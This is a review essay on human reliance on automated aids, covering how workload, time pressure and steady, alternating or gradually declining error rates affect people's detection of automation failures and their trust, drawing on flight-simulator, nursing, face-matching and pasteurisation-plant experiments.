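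The real effect may be larger. The analysis excluded four students who scored below 50% on difficult shapes when the more reliable aid was wrong, on the grounds that they weren't engaging with the task. They may not have been, but following the aid's bad advice would produce the same scores.

These students had no other task and only the shapes got harder, so the experiment shows what happens when d falls, but not what happens when checking takes more time or effort.

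Time pressure can have a similar effect. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, 129 people saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and decided whether each pair showed the same person. After the faces had disappeared, they saw the answer of a simulated recognition system, which they knew to be 92.3% accurate. They could then change their own answer, but they couldn't look at the faces again to check the system's. Their initial accuracy was about 63% with two seconds and 68% with ten. They relied more on the system when they had less time to look, changing their answer on 17.7% of pairs with two seconds and 14.8% with ten.

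People with less time did not clearly accept more of the system's errors. After they saw a wrong answer from the system, their accuracy fell by 44.4% of its initial level in the two-second condition, 45.3% in the five-second condition and 31.1% in the ten-second condition. The difference was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors in each condition. Whether people switched to the system's answer depended far more on their own confidence than on whether the system was right. People who had been guessing switched on 30% of pairs when the system was right and 33% when it was wrong, while those who had felt certain switched on 6.7% in both cases.

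An automated aid doesn't necessarily offset the accuracy people lose under time pressure. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports that screeners' accuracy fell from 90.4% under low time pressure to 83.7% under high, mainly because they missed more targets. Averaged over both levels of pressure, their accuracy was slightly lower with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%).

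There is no direct evidence that workload stops people updating their estimate of an advisor. The closest evidence comes from the second experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which mixed the two aids at random within each session. In the first experiment, where each aid had its own session, wrong suggestions clearly reduced accuracy only when they came from the more reliable aid. When the aids were mixed, students reacted to a wrong suggestion in much the same way whichever aid made it, and the same was true of right suggestions. Zhang and colleagues think that, because their attention was limited, students may have struggled to tell the aids apart. That is plausible, but the experiment changed how the aids were presented, not how busy the students were.

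### Wrong advice without extra work

People also follow wrong advice in studies that don't try to overload them. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods gave 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses ten patient cases each. Participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with AI annotations that pointed out relevant data, or with both. Every case showed the patient's vital signs and laboratory results.

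*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Doing better meant showing more concern for patients heading for an emergency and less for the others. The percentages are relative to the gap between those two ratings when participants worked without AI. If they normally rated emergencies five points higher, a 100% decline would leave no gap, and a 120% decline would mean rating emergencies one point lower than the others.

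The algorithm's predictions were misleading even on some cases that participants handled easily on their own, and participants then got those cases wrong too. Annotations did little to help, even when the data they highlighted didn't support the prediction.

The checking rule doesn't explain this well, because it treats checking as a choice. Follow-up analyses by Morey and his colleagues suggested that participants were still trying and had not deliberately left the decision to the AI. The prediction seems to have changed how they interpreted the evidence. If so, wrong advice can itself make a check less accurate. The study did not vary workload, so it can't show whether busier nurses would have done worse. Its results do mean that if people follow wrong advice in an experiment run only at high workload, researchers can't attribute this to the workload.

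### Bored monitors and ignored alerts

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews evidence that people with little to do are often not the best at checking. People's minds wander more during long, easy and monotonous tasks. In one flight-simulator study, pilots thought more about unrelated matters when the automation was flying and they had nothing to do, although they could have used the time to plan ahead. Yet in the multi-task flight experiments, which the review also covers, people missed more failures when they had other tasks than when monitoring was their only job. A low workload leaves people more attention for checking, but they may not use it that way if they are bored. The danger is probably smaller with an advisor that needs a decision on every case than with a machine that runs for hours by itself.

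In the prescribing experiment, students who missed the dangerous medicine reported lower mental load than those who caught it. They may have been too relaxed, but it seems at least as likely that they felt less load because they had checked less. In that case, their low workload was a result of relying on the software, not a cause of it.

Busy people sometimes rely less on automated help. Clinicians override 49% to 96% of the alerts from decision-support systems, according to *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, and one explanation is that they get too much information in too little time. Many of these overrides are justified, so the figures are not error rates. Conklin and colleagues cite a survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention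 on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research showing that people take less algorithmic advice when it is harder to process.

These findings are compatible with those on time pressure if busy people tend to choose whatever takes least effort. A doctor who sees an alert has usually already chosen a medicine, and dismissing the alert lets them carry on. In the drone task, going along with the coloured frame takes one button press and no thought. The explanation also fits the prescribing experiment, where students had to give a reason to keep a medicine after an alert, and most removed the safe medicine after a false alarm. None of these studies varied the effort of accepting advice separately from the effort of rejecting it, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is right, people will be influenced more by advice that saves work and less by advice that creates it as they get busier.

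### When not checking is reasonable

In the points example, the busy person who suspects every case equally loses 200 points by never checking and would lose 350 by always checking. Never checking is the better choice, even though it means following all 20 wrong recommendations. Lower accuracy on wrong advice under high workload therefore doesn't by itself show that people's judgement has got worse.

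The face-matching participants, who did worse than the system alone, arguably relied on it too little. They were right on about 65% of pairs by themselves, so if their mistakes were independent of the system's, the system was right about 86% of the time when they disagreed with it. With its help, they scored 77.6% in the two-second condition and 79.8% in the ten-second one. Relying on it more under time pressure was sensible, at least if all errors are equally bad. They may not be at passport control, where letting one impostor through could be worse than delaying several genuine travellers.

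The students in the prescribing experiment are much harder to defend. Looking up a medicine took seconds, some could do serious harm, and the students knew that the software was sometimes wrong. A busy drone operator who has learned that the AI mislabels vehicles under trees but accepts those labels anyway also has little excuse, unless the other work is very urgent.

Deciding sensibly whether to check advice requires a realistic estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Someone whose estimate is years out of date can weigh the decision carefully and still decide wrongly. The benefits and risks of skipping a check may also fall on different people. A nurse who skips one has more time for other patients, but the patient whose chart went unchecked bears the risk. The hospital largely determines how much other work a nurse must put off to make a check, because it decides how many patients each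 nurse looks after.

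## Steady and changing error rates

People who seldom check a machine can keep an outdated estimate of its reliability. In the early 1990s, Raja Parasuraman and his collaborators suspected that a steady failure rate made this more likely. They compared automation with constant reliability to automation whose reliability changed every ten minutes, among people who had two other tasks and people who had none. Their experiments are still the closest test of how error pattern and workload act together, although the participants supervised a machine rather than taking advice from it.

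*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the busy version, with 24 adults. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the middle of one window, and switched pumps on and off in another to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. A third window showed four temperature and pressure gauges, whose pointers normally wavered around the centre. Each ten-minute block included 16 malfunctions, at unpredictable intervals, in which a pointer moved off centre.

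The automation usually caught the malfunction. A red light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the key for that gauge. Pressing the right key made the pointer jump back to the centre. If the participant didn't respond, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, apparently without any message about the miss.

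In the constant-rate group, the automation caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) in every ten-minute block for half the participants and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the rest. In the alternating-rate group, it switched between those two levels from one block to the next. Participants therefore had either two or seven malfunctions left to find in each block. Both groups averaged 4.5 per person per block, so neither had more practice at finding them.

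The constant-rate automation was constant only in how often it missed malfunctions. Parasuraman and colleagues spread the malfunctions evenly over the four gauges in a nearly random order, and describe no rule for which malfunctions the automation missed. Nobody in either group could have learned to watch one gauge more closely. The experiment therefore can't show how people would cope with an advisor that always makes the same mistake, such as mislabeling vehicles under trees, even though later authors often describe the constant-rate automation as "consistent".

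### Two hours at the gauges

Participants completed 12 blocks over four sessions. Parasuraman and colleagues predicted that the two groups would perform equally well at first and gradually diverge, and they broadly did. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the alternating-rate group caught significantly more of the automation's failures in each of the other eleven. After the fourth block, it caught more than 80% of them, while the constant-rate group's detection rate stayed low.

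The alternating-rate group was already somewhat ahead in the first block. The error pattern can't have caused this lead, because no rate had changed yet and half of each group was working with each level of reliability. The lead must have been due to chance, or to this group happening to contain better monitors. A large difference in ability is unlikely, since both groups had done about equally well when they watched the gauges without automation, but some of the later gap may have been there from the start.

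In the last two blocks, the experimenters switched the automation off to simulate a breakdown. The constant-rate group then caught a larger share of the malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the alternating-rate group. This is in one respect the fairest comparison in the experiment, because everyone had to find the same 16 malfunctions in each block without help. People seem to have kept whatever habits they had formed over the previous 100 minutes.

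Parasuraman and colleagues were surprised to find no significant difference between the two halves of the constant-rate group. People whose automation missed seven faults in every block were about as bad at noticing these failures as people whose automation missed two. But if the groups were of equal size, each half contained only six people, and a participant with two failures to find could score only 0%, 50% or 100% in any one block. The study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

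*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) collects several follow-up papers. In one of them, the detection rate was about 32% with unchanging automation and over 75% when people monitored the gauges by hand. Together with the 80% for the alternating-rate group, these figures give a rough idea of how many of the 16 malfunctions the person and the automation caught between them.

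| | Caught by the automation | Left to the person | Caught by the person | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Constant rate, 87.5% | 14 | 2 | 0.6 | 14.6 |
| Constant rate, 56.25% | 9 | 7 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| Alternating rate | 11.5 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 15.1 |

On these figures, a participant would have caught slightly more malfunctions with alternating automation than with automation that was always at the higher level, even though the alternating automation caught 2.5 fewer per block. A participant with steady, poor automation would have done a little worse than with none. The constant-rate group showed very little resilience, since its detection rate for faults the automation missed was more than 40 percentage points below the unaided level. The alternating-rate group did not fall below that level.

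### When monitoring was the only task

Parasuraman and colleagues' 1993 journal article covers two experiments with 40 people in total. The first closely matches the one in the 1992 report, so the 24 people in the report are probably among the 40. In that experiment, people also had two other tasks, and they detected far fewer of the automation's failures when the failure rate was constant than when it alternated. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In the other experiment, people only had to watch the automated gauges. They detected failures very well, and changes in reliability made no difference.

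A steady error rate therefore seriously disadvantaged busy people but apparently did not harm people who had no other task. If the main effect of workload were to stop people learning a pattern, steady errors would instead have helped people who had no other task, and that advantage would have disappeared under high workload.

The single-task experiment found no effect, but it could not have shown much difference between error patterns if nearly everyone caught nearly every fault. Fainter pointer movements might have revealed a difference even among people with a single task. The two experiments also tested only zero and two extra tasks, so they can't show whether the disadvantage grows steadily with workload or appears only past a certain point.

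The kind of workload also matters. Steering and fuel management were visual tasks in other parts of the screen, so participants had to look away from the gauges to do them. Any disadvantage from looking away should be smaller if the other task is spoken, or if the advice appears on the object itself, as in the drone task.

### Why would a steady rate make people miss more?

Parasuraman and colleagues based their prediction on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. People form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and they hold that view more firmly each time they encounter the device again under the same conditions. Langer thought that routine, repetition and very high or very low workload encouraged this. On this account, the constant-rate group decided early how good the automation was and stopped reassessing it, while the changing-rate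 group kept reassessing it.

Proponents of this account predicted a gap that would widen with time, which counts in its favour. But they inferred the fixed belief from the missed faults and did not measure it separately. The account also does not easily explain the behaviour of people whose automation missed seven malfunctions in every block. If these people had formed a fixed view that the automation missed nearly half of all faults, they should have watched the gauges closely.

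They may never have formed that view, because they didn't see most of the failures. Someone who catches 32% of seven failures notices about two per block, along with nine red lights, so the automation appears to have caught 9 of about 11 malfunctions, or 80%. With the more reliable automation, a participant with the same detection rate would notice one failure about every 15 minutes, and the automation would appear to be right about 96% of the time. The true difference of 31 percentage points would look like 16, which might help explain why the two halves of the group behaved so similarly.

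A participant who catches 80% of failures gets much better information. If the automation alternates between good and bad blocks, it appears to that participant to be right about 90% of the time in a good block and 62% in a bad one. Participants who monitor well therefore keep finding reasons to continue, which poor monitors miss. This loop could maintain the difference between the two groups, but it doesn't explain how the difference arose.

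Contrast between periods is a possible explanation. A jump from two failures in ten minutes to seven is more noticeable than a steady rate of seven, and it might lead people to check the gauges again whether or not they hold a settled belief about the automation. Contrast would also explain why a high failure rate did not help by itself. An experiment could test this by changing the reliability gradually between the same two levels. If sudden contrast matters, people should benefit less from the gradual change, whereas on Langer's account any change should help to keep their minds open.

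Other explanations rely on how people learn to divide their attention. Steering and fuel management need a response every few seconds, while checking the gauges usually reveals nothing that needs doing. That experience alone could lead people to look at the gauges less. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a simulation of this general kind, a network of simple units that learns from examples. It reproduced the drop in detection under automation, the effects of task complexity and changing reliability, and people's recovery after a period of manual control.

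A model that learns can therefore produce these results without anything like Langer's premature commitment. But the results were already well known when the model appeared, so reproducing them was an easier test than predicting them. None of these experiments separates the effects of belief, contrast and learned attention, and all three could contribute.

### Were the participants complacent?

During practice, Parasuraman and colleagues asked participants to give equal attention to all three tasks. Before the experiment itself, they told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel because the gauges would now be automated. They also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

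Someone who looked at the gauges less often after hearing this was partly following instructions. The change of instruction probably explains some of the drop from the manual detection rate. It can't explain the difference between the groups, because everyone heard the same instruction. But that difference might still depend on the instruction, if a steady error rate is harmful only to people who already have permission to look away.

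In *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, Prinzel (2002) used much the same tasks but told 30 people, most of them student pilots, to concentrate on all three equally. The automation either caught 87.5% of malfunctions throughout or alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. Prinzel scored detection with an index that accounts for false alarms. When the scores are converted into percentage points, participants' hit rate exceeded their false alarm rate by about 71 points with alternating reliability and 54 points with constant reliability.

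The effect can therefore occur without an instruction to concentrate on other tasks. In Prinzel's experiment, however, only some people showed it. Participants had earlier taken a dull half-hour test in which they had to spot slightly longer lines, and had rated how confident they were in their ability to do it. The less confident half did worse with constant reliability than with alternating reliability, while the more confident half did well with both. The two halves had been equally good at spotting the lines, so the difference seems to lie in confidence rather than skill.

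Prinzel's results also changed little over the four sessions, so they don't support the idea that the gap widens with experience. The experiment varied task difficulty too, but Prinzel doesn't report detection scores for each combination of error pattern and difficulty, so the reported results don't directly show whether the effect of error pattern depends on workload. Participants could also hand the steering over to the automation when the tasks got hard. In the less confident half, 87% did so, compared with none in the more confident half, so the difficult condition was not equally difficult for everyone.

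A more basic objection is that missed faults don't show that anyone checked too little unless there is a standard for how often people should check. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who complained in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

Each fault on the gauges lasted ten seconds. Someone who looked at the gauges at regular intervals and recognised any fault present would catch 32% of the faults by looking every 31 seconds, and 80% by looking every 12.5 seconds. Whether every 31 seconds is too seldom depends on how much each look worsens the steering and how bad it is to miss a fault. Participants in the 1992 experiment were told what to concentrate on, but were given no stated penalty for a missed fault or for poor steering.

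Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the flight tasks and calculated which had the lowest. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This conflicts with the checking rule in the previous section, under which people should check less when errors are rarer. Both can hold if no fault may be missed, because a person must then look at least every ten seconds, whether there are two faults or seven.

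Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to eye-movement data from an earlier experiment and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than others, but improved over time. They concluded that complacency did not cause the poor monitoring, since a complacent person should get worse as confidence in the system grows. The result fits better with people starting with a bad strategy and slowly improving it than with an early belief becoming fixed.

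The best evidence that the constant-rate group checked too little is that the alternating-rate group caught far more faults, yet was no slower to respond and no worse at steering or managing fuel. If a look takes one second, looking every 12.5 seconds instead of every 31 takes up only about 5% more of a person's time. The constant-rate group could probably have checked much more often and lost little.

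Even this evidence could have missed a small drop in performance from extra checking. In another experiment in the same 1992 report, participants differed so widely in how well they managed the fuel that an apparent benefit of automation was not statistically significant, and similar variation could have hidden a small effect here. Participants also had no way to know that a few more looks would affect their performance so little, so "complacent" seems a harsh word for what they did.

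### Repeating the experiment

In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre of the screen. Prinzel reports that they again found poor detection when reliability was constant but not when it alternated. They tested only the higher of the two constant reliability levels because both had produced equally poor monitoring before. The same research group ran this replication with largely the same tasks, so it confirms the result but doesn't show how far it extends.

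Experienced pilots also detect fewer malfunctions when they use automation with a steady error rate, although the drop seems smaller for them. In a comparison in Morrison's collection, eight pilots detected about 70% of malfunctions by hand and about 55% with automation. The 12 non-pilots did worse overall but followed the same pattern. The comparison did not include alternating reliability, so it can't show whether a changing rate would have helped the pilots.

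Later experiments disagree about whether it matters how high a constant error rate is. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. They noticed fewer failures when workload was high, but their detection rate hardly varied with reliability. Eye tracking showed that they spread their attention almost equally over the displays rather than concentrating on the one that failed most often.

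Singh, Tiwari and Singh found the opposite with 120 non-pilots, who each did the flight tasks at a single level of reliability, either low, moderate or high. Complacency, which they define as an inability to detect malfunctions, was greater when reliability was high. People in the 2019 experiment, by contrast, had to keep track of several levels at once, which may have been too difficult. The 1992 experiment also gave each person in the constant-rate group a single level and found no difference, but with a fifth as many people. Most likely, higher reliability does make people miss a larger share of failures, but the effect was too small for the 1992 experiment to detect.

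Some of the drop in detection may be unrelated to the error rate. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) studied how well people notice a single failure in an otherwise reliable system. *Experimental Investigation of Relationship between Complacency and Tendency to Use Automation System* (Maehigashi, Miwa and colleagues, 2012) reports that they found people's ability to sustain attention declined more under high workload than under low. People who haven't yet seen a failure can't have noticed whether failures are steady or changing. If busy people miss even a single failure, flagging attention probably contributes to the poor results in longer experiments too.

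An older experiment shows that long exposure is not always harmful. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), whose work Prinzel summarises, gave people an aid that failed once early and once late in a two-hour simulated air traffic control session. Participants responded slowly to the first failure but faster to the second. Parasuraman and his collaborators thought complacency had not developed because the session was too short and participants had only one thing to monitor. In their own work, complacency appeared after about 20 minutes, so the lack of other tasks is the more convincing reason.

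### Reliability that declines without warning

The alternating automation's reliability changed by 31 percentage points at a time. Real systems may get worse by much less, for example when a camera lens slowly becomes dirty. The scratch-inspection experiment that Tan and colleagues reanalysed in 2026 shows how long such a change can go unnoticed. Each participant completed 12 scenarios. Each scenario had at least 60 training cases to establish the aid's reliability, then 100 cases in which that reliability might have dropped by 5 or 10 points.

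Under the fitted model, if the aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, a typical participant has about a 14% chance of reporting the drop within 20 cases and a 94% chance within 100. Twenty cases are too few to tell the two levels apart with much confidence, so being slow to report the drop is not really a failing.

People also varied widely in how readily they reported a decline. After 40 cases of the same decline, a typical participant has about a 50% chance of having reported it. The chance would be 88% for someone one standard deviation more inclined than average to report a fault, and 15% for someone one standard deviation less inclined. If an organisation relies on a single operator to notice a decline, its chance of catching one therefore depends heavily on who that operator is.

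In the original experiment, people reported larger declines sooner and more accurately. When the aid started out more reliable, they were slower to report a decline but more often right. Tan and colleagues suggest that people with a good aid treat the first few extra errors as bad luck. This resembles Langer's early commitment, but it can also be sensible, because someone with long experience of a good aid has reason to want more evidence before deciding that it has changed.

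These conditions were more favourable than those in many jobs. Participants inspected every screen themselves, knew that the aid might become less reliable and had no other task. Someone who is also steering an aircraft would see only some of the errors and presumably need much longer. Tan and colleagues also cite experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which people's estimates of an aid's reliability changed but lagged behind the true figure, and people did not always change how often they accepted its advice.

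A small decline in reliability therefore gives people little of the benefit that alternating reliability seems to provide, because a changing error rate can keep people alert only if they notice the change. Until they notice it, a gradual decline affects them much as a constant error rate would, except that their estimate of the rate is now wrong.

How quickly people notice a failure also depends on whether it is sudden or gradual. Maehigashi and colleagues had 35 students search for letters on a screen while an automated vehicle followed a line on the same screen. Sometimes the automation stopped suddenly, and sometimes its ability to follow the line declined to zero over 40 seconds. Students took control about 1 second after a sudden failure, but 23 to 25 seconds after the start of a gradual one.

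Much of that delay was harmless, because the vehicle is still close to the line early in a gradual failure. When the students took over after a gradual failure, the vehicle was about 10 pixels off, compared with about 20 after a sudden failure, and it counted as off the line only beyond 30. But the small deviations in gradual failures lasted much longer, so their total was more than twice that of sudden failures.

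In this experiment, students responded no more slowly, and if anything slightly faster, when they had four times as many letters to search. But they missed fewer than one letter in 100 even in the busy condition, so the search may not have taken enough attention to slow their responses. The vehicle was also on the same part of the screen as the letters, unlike the gauges in the flight experiments.

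### Practice with failures

If people overlook failures because they have seen too few, training could include some. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews two experiments by Bahner and colleagues with an aid much closer to an advisor. Participants looked after a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When something broke, the aid named a cause and suggested what to do, and participants could check this against other readings before acting.

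When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it in one experiment and 75% in the other. These people had tended to accept diagnoses without checking them fully. The tendency was stronger among those who had never seen the aid fail, for example in training. Few people who opened all the necessary readings followed the wrong diagnosis.

Research by Manzey and colleagues suggests that a failure affects people more than a period of good performance does, so a few failures in training could have a large effect. But they also find that people may follow wrong advice because they don't look at the contradicting evidence, because they look and decide to trust the aid anyway, or because they look without taking it in. Experiencing failures gives people a reason to open the readings. It is less obvious that it would help someone who already has them open but doesn't register what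 they show.

The 1992 experiment suggests that people learn little from failures they miss. Participants whose automation had the lower constant reliability had seven failures to learn from in every block and still monitored badly. Trainers should therefore make sure that people know when the aid has failed, and show them what they would have seen had they checked.

### Spells of manual control

Another remedy is to return the task to people from time to time. In an experiment in Morrison's collection, 18 non-pilots did flight tasks over nine ten-minute blocks. In the first four blocks, they all monitored automated gauges and caught about 35% of the failures. In the fifth, one group took over the gauges completely, a second group did so only if its members had been catching too few failures, and a control group kept the automation throughout. When the automation returned, the first two groups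 caught about 62% of its failures. The control group caught about 30% in the sixth block.

The benefit faded over the remaining blocks. In another experiment, participants took over the gauges in both the fifth and eighth blocks, and their improvement lasted. Experienced pilots also monitored better after a manual block. Having everyone take over on a fixed schedule worked about as well as having only those who were doing badly take over.

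A manual block, like alternating reliability, includes a period when people have to find faults themselves. The automation catches nothing during the block, so people have to find every fault. They see 16 faults in ten minutes and get into the habit of looking for them. The two effects may have the same cause, which would fit the computer simulation that reproduced both.

Under manual control, however, people miss malfunctions that good automation would have caught. Suppose that automation catches 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each block and that people catch 75% by hand. Suppose also that people catch 62% of the malfunctions the automation misses if they have already worked a manual block, and 30% if they haven't. Over five blocks, about 73 of the 80 malfunctions are caught whether the first block is manual or all five are automated. If the automation catches only 9 of 16, the totals are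 about 65 with the manual block and 56 without it.

On these assumptions, manual periods are clearly worthwhile when the automation is poor. When it is good, they are worthwhile only if they also prepare people for a complete breakdown, or if the failures that the automation misses are more serious than the ones it catches. Switching too often may also do harm. In a preliminary analysis of another experiment in the collection, people performed worse in sessions with more switches between automatic and manual steering. Switching every ten minutes seems safe, since Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting loss of performance when people returned to manual control on that schedule.

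With an advisor, the equivalent would be to hide its recommendations for a while and let people decide alone. None of these experiments tried that. The drone operator would see a run of objects without coloured frames, which would also show how accurate the operator currently is without help. The loss in accuracy would depend on how much better the advisor is than the operator, and could be considerable in the dark.

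## The size and spacing of errors

The alternating automation in the flight experiments concentrated its misses in every other ten-minute block. Errors can also be bunched much more closely, with several wrong outputs in a row, or occur one at a time among correct outputs. When the machine produces a quantity, its errors can also vary in size. Most experiments on the size and spacing of errors measured how much people trusted the machine rather than how many of its errors they caught.

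Trust ratings may not show how well people detect errors, since someone who misses every error may rate the machine highly, while someone who catches them all has good reason to rate it low. A fall in trust protects people only if it makes them start checking more before the errors end.

### Steady and erratic pumps

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, had people run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the simulation and describes how it works. A pump moves raw milk from a vat through a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at 70 to 85°C is ready, cooler milk returns to the vat, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. Participants controlled the heating by hand and could either control the pump themselves or leave it to an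 automatic controller. They also had to keep the vat from running dry.

In Jieun Lee's version, the pump either matched the target flow exactly, exceeded it by 10% every time, or missed it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2%. The on-screen flow reading was also exact, always 10% too high, or randomly wrong. Combining the three kinds of pump with the three kinds of reading gave nine plants. A random error with a 2% standard deviation averages about 1.6% in size, so the pump's constant error was about six times as large.

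Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. According to Jieun Lee's account, trust grew with experience when the pump was exact or had a constant error, but not when its error varied. Lee and See (2004) draw a stronger contrast in their review *Trust in automation*, citing Muir and Moray's study and a later one to conclude that a small fault with unpredictable results affected trust more than a large constant one.

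Their explanation is that people can come to trust a machine with a systematic fault once they have a strategy for controlling it. An operator who wants 20 litres a second from a pump that always delivers 10% too much can ask for 18.2, but can't adjust the request to cancel a random error.

People who trusted the automation less also monitored it more and preferred to do the job by hand. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) found the same link between distrust and monitoring in a similar plant. These results suggest that a small erratic fault may keep people more watchful than a large steady one. That could help them catch other failures, though more monitoring doesn't guarantee it.

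People who distrusted one function of a component also came to distrust its other functions, but not an independent component in the same plant. If people think of an advisor as a single component, its errors on vehicles could make them doubt its labels for everything else.

### Repeating the pasteurisation experiment

Jieun Lee's first experiment followed the original procedure with 12 male students, who trained for 8 to 17 sessions and then ran each of the nine plants four times. Three failed to control the vat level and crashed the plant, so the analysis covers only nine people. This appears to be the study that Lee and colleagues published in 2021 as *Revisiting human-machine trust*. FORRT's database of replications records the study's outcome as "failed" in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*.

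Much of what failed to replicate concerns the basis of people's trust. Muir and Moray had found that trust in an unfamiliar machine depends first on faith that it will cope in future, then on whether people feel they can count on it, and finally on how predictable it is from moment to moment. In the replication, feeling able to count on the pump was the best predictor of trust at every stage. The original participants had also based their trust mainly on the pump's competence, such as whether it produced the flow they requested. The new participants gave more weight to whether it fulfilled its role in the plant, which included maintaining the level in the vat.

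Long, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, saw this failure as a reason to repeat the experiment again. Jieun Lee also ran a shorter version with 12 engineering students, ten of whom provided usable data. Its results on the basis of trust were mostly similar.

The other failure to replicate matters more for error patterns. Errors in the pump and errors in the reading both affected overall trust in the original experiment, but only errors in the reading had a significant effect in Jieun Lee's two experiments. The table shows average trust out of 100, calculated from the ratings for the nine plants.

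| | Pump, first experiment | Pump, shorter experiment | Reading, first experiment | Reading, shorter experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 80.3 | 81.4 | 83.0 | 83.6 |
| Always 10% too high | 76.3 | 75.7 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Random error | 80.3 | 81.3 | 74.9 | 74.7 |

When the reading was wrong, trust was lowest if the error was random, as Lee and See's summary would predict. But when the pump itself was wrong, trust was lowest if the error was constant. The differences between pumps were not statistically significant, but were in the same direction both times. In the first experiment, trust also grew over the four runs with the exact pump and the randomly wrong one, but not with the pump that always delivered too much. Muir and Moray had found the reverse for the two faulty pumps.

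One likely reason is that the pump's constant error did more damage. If milk enters the vat at 20 litres a second and the pump removes 22, a vat holding 500 litres will be empty after 250 seconds unless someone steps in. If the pump instead has a random error of 2% that changes every second, the surpluses and shortfalls mostly cancel out, and the volume will typically drift by only about six litres in that time.

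Participants' scores, measured as the share of milk they successfully pasteurised, fit this explanation. In the first experiment, scores averaged 90.8% with the constant pump error and 95.1% with the random one. In the shorter experiment, the averages were 83.6% and 89.2%. Participants cared a lot about their scores, according to Jieun Lee, and those with higher scores tended to report slightly more trust.

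The consistent error therefore hurt people more than the erratic one, even though it was the one they could have corrected. A consistent error is easier to cope with only if people work out what it is, and they apparently didn't. In interviews after the first experiment, nine of the 12 students said they had noticed errors, but they couldn't tell errors in the pump from errors in the reading.

These results don't refute Lee and See's conclusion, because the pump's random error may have been too small to notice. Jieun Lee set the default flow at 20 litres a second, but the display in the original study showed 80. A 2% error is 0.4 litres a second at the lower flow and 1.6 at the higher one.

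It is also unclear why trust was lower with the random reading than with the random pump. In the first experiment, average trust was 74.7 with an exact pump and a random reading, and 84.9 with a random pump and an exact reading, though both make the number on the screen flicker. The number may have flickered more with the random reading, but Jieun Lee doesn't give the size of its random error. With nine or ten people in each analysis, chance could also explain some of the difference.

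The constant error in this study was much larger than the random errors, so its size may have hidden any advantage of being regular. A fairer test would compare constant and random errors of the same average size.

### How long one error affects trust

John Lee found that a fault affected trust over several trials. According to Lee and See, trust falls and then recovers after a temporary fault, but with a persistent fault it keeps falling until people understand the fault and learn to accommodate it. The effect of a single fault is greatest immediately afterwards and then fades exponentially.

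A simple formula that behaves in this way is

new trust = old trust + a × (outcome − old trust)

where the outcome is 100 if the machine was right and 0 if it was wrong, and a is how strongly the person reacts to each case. With a = 0.2, one error reduces trust from 100 to 80, and nine correct outputs bring it back to about 97.

Suppose an advisor makes five errors in 50 cases. If the errors come in a row, trust falls from 100 to 33. If one comes every ten cases, trust never falls below 77. Each error reduces trust by the same total amount over time in both patterns, but the reductions accumulate only when the errors come in a row.

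This difference matters if people change their behaviour only when trust falls below some level. Someone who decides alone whenever their trust is below 60 will follow the first three of five consecutive errors, then decide alone and catch the last two if their own judgement is right. They will also decide alone on the next three cases, when the advice is correct again. If the errors are spaced out, the same person will follow all five.

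Real people don't react so uniformly. Lee and See report that an automated system's worst behaviour tends to determine how much people trust it. Trust alone wasn't enough in John Lee's own model, which also included people's confidence in controlling the plant by hand and their individual biases. The model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in their use of the automatic controllers.

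### Errors in a row and errors at intervals

Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2000), in *Dynamics of Trust in Automated Systems Dependent on Occurrence Patterns of Malfunctions*, compared consecutive malfunctions with spaced ones while keeping the total failure rate the same. Consecutive malfunctions reduced trust, while spaced ones had little effect on it. They based this conclusion on measures such as how long people took to decide and how often they intervened. These measures reflect people's behaviour better than a questionnaire would, although taking longer to decide or intervening more often doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions or interventions.

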